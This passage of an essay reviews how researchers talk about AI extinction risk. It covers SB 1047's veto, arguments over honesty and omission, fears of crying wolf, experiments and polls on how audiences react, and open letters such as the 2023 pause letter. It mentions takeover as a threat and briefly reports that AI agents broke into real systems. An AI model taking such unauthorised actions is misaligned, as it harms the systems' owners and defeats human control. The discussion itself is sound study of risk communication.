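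He describes the bill as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports, which understates it. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that it would also have imposed a form of liability on developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that companies would have had to be able to switch off the models they directly controlled. Because the bill was stronger than he suggests, there was less reason to find it suspicious.

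Soares's evidence that politicians misunderstood the California bill came from two Republicans who had no vote on it. Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". But Axios' *Where JD Vance stands on tech policy* (2024) reports that Vance made his remark at a US Senate hearing, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* reports that Cruz made much the same complaint at a session on federal legislation.

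Some politicians had the opposite complaint. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. The Nation (2024) quotes other members of Congress using almost the same words. Wiener replied to Lofgren that the bill dealt with dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind weren't its focus.

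Soares's friend can argue that even a hint of extinction put Lofgren off, while Soares can argue that she called the risk hypothetical because nobody had made the case for it in the bill. The bill failed even though prominent researchers backed it in strong terms. In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and warned of severe risks from the next generation of AI.

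The governor's reasons don't fit either lesson well. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". A milder bill with the same threshold would have had the same fault, and more talk of extinction wouldn't have supplied the evidence he wanted. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones. One of Soares's commenters thought AI companies and investors had probably talked him into the veto, in which case the wording would hardly have mattered.

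An outcome is evidence for one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. If the friend's theory and Soares's theory both implied a 60% chance that the bill would fail, the veto should leave an onlooker as undecided as before. To learn more, the onlooker would need to know what would have happened to a different bill.

| Version of the bill | The friend's view | Soares's view | What happened |
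|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | Better chance of passing | Leaves the real problem out of the debate | Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025 |
| SB 1047 as passed | Slightly too controversial | Too timid to be understood | Newsom vetoed it |
| Openly about extinction | Worse chance of passing | Better for the debate, whether or not it passed | Nobody tried it |

SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, is the closest thing to a test of the friend's view. Wiener sponsored it too, and it relies mainly on transparency. It passed, which is some evidence that a milder bill had a better chance. But by then a year had gone by, AI had improved, and Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice.

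Soares might not mind this result. In the comments, he recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory might be hindsight. The veto couldn't have settled his disagreement with his friend, because his friend was asking which bill would become law, while Soares was asking which would teach people the most.

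Later events were just as hard to interpret. When Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, some of Soares's friends thought the senator sounded dismissive, but Soares was pleased that he had raised the subject. By June 2025 Cruz was pushing to stop states from regulating AI, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that campaigners planned advertisements reminding conservatives of his past alarm about AI "going rogue". In September 2026 he called the risk "scary as hell". A politician can talk about the danger for years without supporting any particular law, so getting him to talk is a modest success.

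### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), who ran the AI company Conjecture, argued that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They said many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it continued, but publicly promoted milder measures to seem reasonable. Leahy and Alfour thought this was bad strategy as well as dishonest. They had often heard that theirs was a minority view, and they blamed allies who agreed with them only in private.

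Their argument mixes three duties that are easier to judge separately. A researcher might think AI is quite likely to take over while lobbying for a law against AI-designed bioweapons, which she also fears.

| Duty | How she could break it |
|---|---|
| Not to lie | A senator asks about takeover, and she says it is very unlikely |
| Not to mislead by omission | She gives a briefing on "the main dangers of AI" and leaves takeover out |
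| To volunteer what she believes | She answers every question about bioweapons truthfully and never brings up takeover |

Almost everyone accepts the duty not to lie. The duty not to mislead is nearly as strong when the audience relies on the speaker for a full picture, as it would at that briefing. The duty to volunteer information is much weaker, because nobody can mention everything they believe, and politicians expect a lobbyist to talk about the bill at hand. It becomes stronger if the danger is severe and the listener has no other way to hear about it. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* thought many policy advisers were in roughly this researcher's position. The commenter didn't consider their silence lying, but worried that officials might fail to take a threat seriously because all their advisers were protecting their own credibility.

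A follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars* (Alfour, 2023), defined lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong, either about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This covers omissions, and people can do it by accident. Alfour allowed exceptions, such as protecting a friend from a murderer, but wanted very high standards for statements about extinction. The definition is too broad. "Liar" is a serious accusation because it normally implies intent, and a careful scientist whom an audience misunderstands doesn't deserve it. The definition would also apply to many people who speak bluntly. Someone who announces that AI will kill us all, without mentioning that many experts disagree, leaves listeners more wrong about the state of opinion. One reply to the original essay pointed out that the word "mislead" would have been enough.

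The essay named Paul Christiano, who had been developing *responsible scaling policies*, as its "loudest silence". In such a policy, an AI company says which test results would oblige it to add protections or pause. Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. At almost the same time, he published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), which he had written the week before because several people had asked where he stood. He wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good responsible scaling policies. He supported the policies anyway, because a pause would be costly and politically difficult. He also conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it imposes a 1% risk of extinction.

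In *We're Not Ready*, published three days after the essay, Karnofsky (2023) answered similar requests to say whether he favoured a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His post refutes the idea that anyone who works for a compromise must hide what they would prefer. It also suggests that asking people directly works better than accusing them.

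Honesty is harder to judge when the answer is vague. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know and called it a very difficult question, then recommended safety standards, outside audits and controls on computing power. One commenter on the essay was fairly sure this answer didn't reflect how worried Matheny was. Another was disappointed by it but thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Only Matheny knows whether it was misleading, since a person can be very worried and still have no idea of the probability. He could have removed the doubt by saying whether he thought the risk was serious.

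### Crying wolf

In 2023, after leading scientists and company heads had signed statements on extinction, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. Its author thought that AI capable of killing everyone was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, people might have seen many benefits, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe, and would remember 2023 as an embarrassment. The dangerous period might then be just beginning, and politicians would be unwilling to risk embarrassing themselves again.

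One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if dangerous AI was decades away, so people would take the subject more seriously over time. The author agreed that this was plausible and perhaps likely. Another commenter doubted it and expected people who found AI useful and apparently harmless to say that the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful.

The optimistic reply looks better three years later, because AI has improved enormously, AI agents have broken into real systems, and far more people discuss extinction than in 2023. But the objection still applies to warnings with deadlines. If nothing terrible has happened by 2031, people will remember that Jacob Coxon said the builders of AI feared it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but few will remember that he described this only as a possibility.

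An accurate probability can also make the researcher who gave it look foolish, because if the risk over ten years really is 10%, everybody will probably survive. That isn't a good reason to stay quiet, since a warning that waits for proof of extinction is useless. The forum post sensibly advised researchers to say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that it could be soon, and that some decisions can't wait. It also suggested saying that dangerous AI was quite likely to take more than a decade, but a researcher who expected it within five years couldn't honestly say that.

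### Crowding out present harms

A June 2023 editorial in Nature, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. The same year, AI researcher Blake Richards said that a politician leaves a meeting remembering only a few points, and that extinction will always be one of them. It may displace a more immediately useful point, such as a warning not to use biased models in mortgage decisions.

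Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, found it absurd to suggest that people can't worry about two things at once. More importantly, they argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price and Connelly doubted that Nature's editors had the expertise to rule out a danger that leading scientists in the field took seriously.

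They estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Evan Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher, and even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is 38,000 times higher. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce such a limit, but these figures are so far above it that "it probably won't happen" is a poor reason to drop the subject.

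Price and Connelly's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had warned his managers about the seals in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

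Boisjoly gave his warning the way advocates of restraint recommend, by presenting data through the proper channels to the people in charge, and it failed. But he was warning about a part his own company had made, in conditions forecast for the next morning. Price and Connelly acknowledge that nobody can speak about AGI with that kind of authority.

Their reply to Nature doesn't fully answer Richards's point, since a politician may be able to worry about two things but not ten. California in 2024 offers a little evidence. Newsom wrote in his veto message that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. The year's loudest argument about catastrophe evidently hadn't stopped the legislature from acting on present harms, although it might have passed even more bills without the distraction. The next section discusses experiments that have tested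 the effect on the public.

### Fear and extreme measures

People who are frightened enough may support things they would normally reject. Yudkowsky, for example, is willing to bomb a rogue data centre, which follows fairly naturally from his belief that everybody would otherwise die. Less dramatic measures can backfire too. Christiano thought a pause on large training runs would have an unclear effect on the risk if only Western countries took part and nobody limited chip production. AI development might move to places with weaker rules, or speed up later with more hardware.

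A commenter on Soares's essay compared people who just say "stop" to Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and had to end. The commenter thought the leftists were right in a sense, but that a great deal depended on what replaced the regime. The commenter took a risk of around 25% seriously, but so felt unable to tell people honestly that AI development "should stop" without saying how. Another reader answered that people who reason like this often end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would love to stop if it could be done well. The commenter admitted making this mistake.

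Fear can also turn into hostility toward people. In the same comments, one participant argued that anyone who really believed in the danger should call those who work on AGI evil, then shame and ostracise them until they quit. The discussion soon turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had pre-ordered Soares's book and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, called the comparison abhorrent and said it gave him no wish to talk to the people making it. Others argued that someone can do terrible things without being an evil person, and that the label prevents conversations that might change their mind. They had the better argument, because we can't infer what AI's builders believe or intend from a forecast that it could kill everyone, and many of them think they are reducing the danger.

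Silence about the danger doesn't make extreme measures less likely, which is the best answer to the worry about them. A government that first hears about the danger during a crisis will have to choose quickly and in a panic. A government that has known for years can compare options and decide in advance what would justify a pause, as Christiano wanted companies to do. So a researcher who gives a frightening forecast should also be ready to say which responses would make things worse.

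### Whether to speak and how to speak

One commenter disagreed with Soares about many things but accepted a narrower version of his advice. The commenter wasn't convinced that people should always share their concerns, but thought that those who do should find a position they can hold without embarrassment and state it as an ordinary, sensible thing to think. That position could be that there is a real existential risk and society should do more about it. It needn't be the claim in the title of Soares's book.

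This makes the choice easier for people with moderate views. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% can be frank without imitating Yudkowsky, and one who thinks a public statement would do no good can stay silent without having to offer false reassurance.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but he thought they shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when the listener finds it contentious. The listener may feel stupid or decide that the speaker is an ideologue, and may find it awkward to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Shlegeris tries to show through his words and tone that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". He learned this partly from his own mistake, after a blogger criticised him for presenting strange beliefs as obvious in a talk that he had hoped would invite objections.

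Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He worried about people who spend so long arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound hesitant when an official asks how bad things look. He thought they would do better to start with what both camps believe, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that these disputes made much difference to how people spoke to officials.

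Their advice fits together well enough in practice. Another reader noticed that Soares's examples of good statements mostly said "I think", while his bad ones told the listener what everyone should agree on. A researcher who follows both men might say:

> I think superintelligent AI could well kill everyone, and I don't think anybody should build it yet. Most people in my field agree that AI will change the world. They disagree much more about whether it would turn on us, but I can tell you why I think it might.

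Soares might find "could well" too timid for someone who thinks disaster is the most likely outcome, and they should say "probably will" instead. Shlegeris's advice would still apply, because even a confident speaker needs to tell listeners which part is in dispute.

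## What experiments show about how audiences react

Nate Soares and his critics drew their lessons about persuasion from a dinner, a veto and some book endorsements. Experiments can test parts of their dispute more fairly, because researchers give people different texts at random and compare their answers. Any difference too large to be chance then comes from the texts. The few studies of warnings about AI mostly measure what people say within about an hour of hearing one.

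### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The largest test so far examined the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in content but not much in tone.

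The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point while the rest did not change their ratings. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

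| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it is the opposite of what the critics would predict. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The −0.42 is what the critics would predict, and it only narrowly failed the corrected test, but it didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. The paper's title is therefore slightly too firm. Hoes and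 Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, and people remained more worried about immediate harms whatever they had read.

A respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislature has to divide limited time and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, counts the result against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Blake Richards's claim was about politicians, who remember only a few points from a meeting. To test it, someone could brief legislative staff on several AI risks, include extinction in the briefing for a random half, and ask them all a week later what they remember.

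Hoes was less restrained when she announced the paper on social media, writing that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", a phrase she and Gilardi hadn't used in the journal. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, calls the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepts the finding, reasoning that any bias Hoes had would have pushed her towards the opposite result.

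### Which warnings people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth of the six themes.

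This result counts against opening a campaign with extinction, but the evidence has three weaknesses. The method gives only relative scores, so the lowest-scoring message might still persuade many people if they saw it alone. Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from contacting a representative. Finally, three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe extinction. One odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which shows how much a single message can affect the results.

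Trippenbach and colleagues want more public pressure for AI regulation, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to fail. They explained its failure partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. They expected that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention, but that most would then dismiss it. They also noted that few people had ever searched the internet for "AI extinction".

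Jacob Coxon's thread later showed that an extinction warning can reach an enormous audience. That is consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' prediction that such warnings would get attention without lasting action, as is a poll taken before the thread. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. People can evidently believe a warning without acting on it. The PauseAI campaigner who had failed to recruit artists through copyright would still disagree about where to start, and nobody has compared the two approaches by counting who turns up.

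### Longer texts and a live talk

Experiments that use headlines and slogans may underestimate how much an argument can change readers' views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They questioned readers before and after, and excluded those who failed a comprehension test from the analysis. After reading the packet, the rest viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

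Hou and colleagues report these changes as *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change. The factor in favor of a change was about 147,000 to 1 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for views on safety testing. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether opinions changed about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. Views on AI replacing human workers seem to have changed little or not at all.

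The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the drop may come from the change in questions. The analysis also looked only at change within the Doomsday group. Participants who had just read several pages of warnings may have guessed what the researchers expected them to say.

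In the main part of the study, Hou and colleagues randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral explanations of AI that either used or avoided human terms. One version said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views, and Hou and colleagues suggest that content may matter more than style. This is the closest evidence here to a test of wording, but neither version was alarming, so it doesn't show whether researchers should write "AI could kill us all" or "AI poses a serious risk".

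Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. About 180 people came, and the results cover the 89 whose two sets of answers could be matched. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

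| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this was a move of only one range, because respondents were choosing from wide ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. The drop among experts amounts to two people.

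This audience was very unusual in already putting the risk at 50%, since the median AI researcher in Katja Grace's survey said 5%. These people had also chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker co-wrote the paper, and some listeners may have wanted to please him. The event is weak evidence against the fear that blunt talk drives newcomers away, because none of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimate. It can't support Soares's larger claim that blunt talk works better than mild talk, because there was no comparison group that heard a mild talk.

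### Polls around September 2026

Coxon's thread was a kind of natural experiment, but few pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. On 30 September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This suggests that three weeks of headlines about extinction hadn't made people less worried about everyday harm, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's result. The question can't show whether fear of extinction rose, because someone could come to fear superintelligence and still find AI useful at work.

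In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found 80% very or somewhat concerned about AI. The difference doesn't show that the warnings calmed people down, because the March question was about AI in general.

Jain's poll also can't be meaningfully compared with one that Politico ran in September, because the two offered different answers to different groups. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds of the more than 2,000 adults in the Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the same poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. In Jain's poll, taken in early summer, 27% of voters called extinction "likely". Comparing that 27% with the two-thirds suggests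 that fear rose sharply, while comparing it with the 17% suggests that fear fell.

For years, YouGov has asked people how concerned they are about "the possibility" that AI will wipe out humanity. YouGov (2023) found 43% very or somewhat concerned in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives 36% for late 2024, and YouGov later reported a rise since March 2025. Concern was already growing well before Coxon resigned, so a higher figure afterwards wouldn't show that he caused the increase. The question is also ambiguous, since a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still say they are "very concerned" because it would be so terrible.

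The same question shows a growing political gap. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was much smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. Politicians of both parties responded to the thread, but their voters may be growing further apart in how much they worry about AI.

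Polls also bear on who should deliver the warning. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought those leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Perhaps people who distrust a company find it more believable when it criticizes its own product. To test this guess, researchers would have to attribute the same warning to different speakers.

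Many people who accept the danger don't want the most drastic response. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held this view. These polls don't suggest that frightening warnings have produced a general demand for extreme measures, though none asked about anything like airstrikes on data centres.

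The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports how about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026, and a similar number in June and July, answered many of the same questions about AI. Asking those questions again now would allow a better comparison by showing whether opinion had departed from its earlier trend, but it couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's thread from the effects of Dario Amodei's essay or the AI agents' break-ins.

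### Evidence from climate science and health

Other fields have better evidence on several of the disputed claims. The results may not carry over to AI, but they show which fears about speaking out are plausible.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested whether advocacy makes climate scientists less credible. They showed each of 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. Readers of five of the six posts rated his credibility about equally high, including those who saw him support limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Only those who saw him call for more nuclear power plants rated it lower. Trust in climate scientists in general didn't differ significantly between the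 six groups.

This suggests that AI researchers lose less credibility by describing a danger than by attaching an unpopular remedy to it, which is roughly what Eliezer Yudkowsky did in Time. But the fictional scientist had a large scientific consensus behind him, and he wasn't saying that his own employer's work might kill everybody. All six messages were also social media posts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether he would have seemed more credible in a journal.

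In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total, using facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the writer expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

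This supports researchers who want to say "between 1% and 50%" instead of "nobody really knows", but it doesn't address Gold's complaint that the public will mistake a guess for a measurement. Van der Bles and colleagues used figures measured or estimated from data, and nobody has measured the chance of extinction. Readers might trust a range for p(doom) just as much, but they would be wrong to treat it as the same kind of figure.

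Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). This means the average person who got the frightening message would score above about 61% of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they assured people that they could do something about the danger and that doing it would help, and when they recommended something people had to do only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

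That last finding casts doubt on the idea that extinction warnings must fail because they remind people of death. But a smoker can quit and a parent can get a child vaccinated, while no individual can make superintelligence safe. The closest equivalent is a political act, such as writing to a representative about a specific bill. Coxon addressed his final appeal to other lab researchers, so most of his readers had no action to take.

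### Which claims have a test behind them

The most confident claims about audiences tend to have the least evidence. The table's middle column covers only the AI studies and polls described above.

| Claim | Evidence from AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms | Three experiments, no consistent effect | None used here |
| They take politicians' time or money away from present harms | Not tested | None used here |
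| People find extinction less compelling than jobs or children | One survey of preferences supports it | None used here |
| Blunt warnings persuade better than mild ones | Not tested | Fear appeals work on average |
| A researcher who takes a stand loses credibility | Not tested | In climate science, only with one of two policies |
| Admitting uncertainty costs trust | Not tested | Slightly, and mostly when expressed in words |
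| An insider persuades better than an outside expert | Not tested | None used here |
| People stop listening if the predicted disaster doesn't come | Not tested | None used here |

The claim about false alarms will be the hardest to test, because it concerns years of warnings and most experiments last less than an hour. Researchers could at least follow the same people over time and see whether those who remember a failed prediction become less willing to believe the next one.

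### The same warning in a post and a paper

None of these studies compares the same warning in a social media post and in a reviewed paper, although that is the choice researchers argue about. If experimenters showed some people a real post and others a real paper, they couldn't tell what caused any difference in reaction, because the paper would be longer, more cautious and more technical, and would carry a journal's name.

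A better experiment would vary length and venue separately. Half the readers would get a three-sentence warning, and half the full argument with its evidence and objections. Within each half, some would see the text laid out as a post and others would see the same text as a peer-reviewed article. About 3,100 readers would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation from either length or venue. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which labels were invented.

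The researchers should first ask readers what they think the author claimed: which event, how likely, by when and under what conditions. They should then ask how likely readers themselves think the event is, whether they trust the author and whether they would support a particular policy. They should repeat the questions a month later, since a strong first impression may fade.

Two additions would make the test more realistic. People in an experiment read what they are given, but hardly anyone who sees a post goes on to read a paper. Another group should get the short post with a link to the full argument, so that the researchers can count how many open it. Some readers should also write a headline for the warning, and a new group should see only those headlines. If the author's "if" and "perhaps" reach this new group more often when the headline writers were given the paper, formal publication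 helps preserve those qualifications even for people who never read the paper.

Both camps could turn out to be right. The short post might frighten more people, while the full paper might leave its readers with a more accurate idea of what the author believes. An experiment could measure how much more misunderstanding comes with the larger audience, but researchers would still have to decide how much they were willing to accept.

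## Joint statements and expert reports

Researchers who distrust both quick posts and slow papers can agree on a text with other people and publish it under many names. The text may be one sentence long or more than 200 pages. Someone drafts it in advance, which rules out careless remarks, and critics have to answer a whole group. The drawback is that everyone involved must accept the wording.

### The pause letter of March 2023

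The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, drafted the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to.

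At first the institute didn't check signatures properly, and false ones got through. One was Yann LeCun's, and he had to announce that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the premise. The false signatures gave opponents an easy excuse to ignore the real ones.

A more serious objection came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter opened by claiming that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". Its first reference was to a 2021 paper on large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who replied within days. "Stochastic Parrots" described harms from existing language models, such as biased output, and warned readers not to mistake fluent text for understanding. The institute was citing the four researchers for a view of machine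 intelligence that they reject. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these.

A referee who knew the paper would probably have caught this. Thousands of signatories either missed it or didn't mind, because people sign a letter to support it and seldom check the footnotes. A long list of names is therefore good evidence that people support a letter, but almost no evidence that they checked its sources.

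### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that goal alongside reducing other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he hadn't wanted a menu of 30 possible measures because it would dilute the message. This time the organisers confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

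DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create *common knowledge* of how many experts took them seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who had kept her fears to herself could now see Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on one list, and she knew that her colleagues had seen it too.

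Readers can infer very little about each person's beliefs from the signatures, since someone who gives extinction a 1% chance this century can sign, and so can someone who expects it by 2030. The statement includes no probability, date or cause. It also includes no request to stop building AI, and the company heads who signed it continued to build it.

A short, one-sentence statement is hard to misquote, but anyone can put a stronger claim above it. The center headed its press release for this one "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had agreed only that both risks should be priorities, not that they are equally large.

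### What people will sign

Leading researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, but hardly any heads of AI companies did apart from Elon Musk. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares it with the extinction statement, which the company heads did sign. That statement stressed existential risk but called for no restrictions.

| Text | Mentions extinction? | What it asks for | Who signed |
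|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No, but asks whether AI might "replace us" | A halt of at least six months to training the most powerful systems | Researchers, Musk, many members of the public |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | That the risk be a global priority | Researchers and heads of three frontier labs, but no leaders from Meta |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Some leading researchers and public figures |
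| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | Government help to build tools for slowing down | More than 1,100 frontier lab employees |

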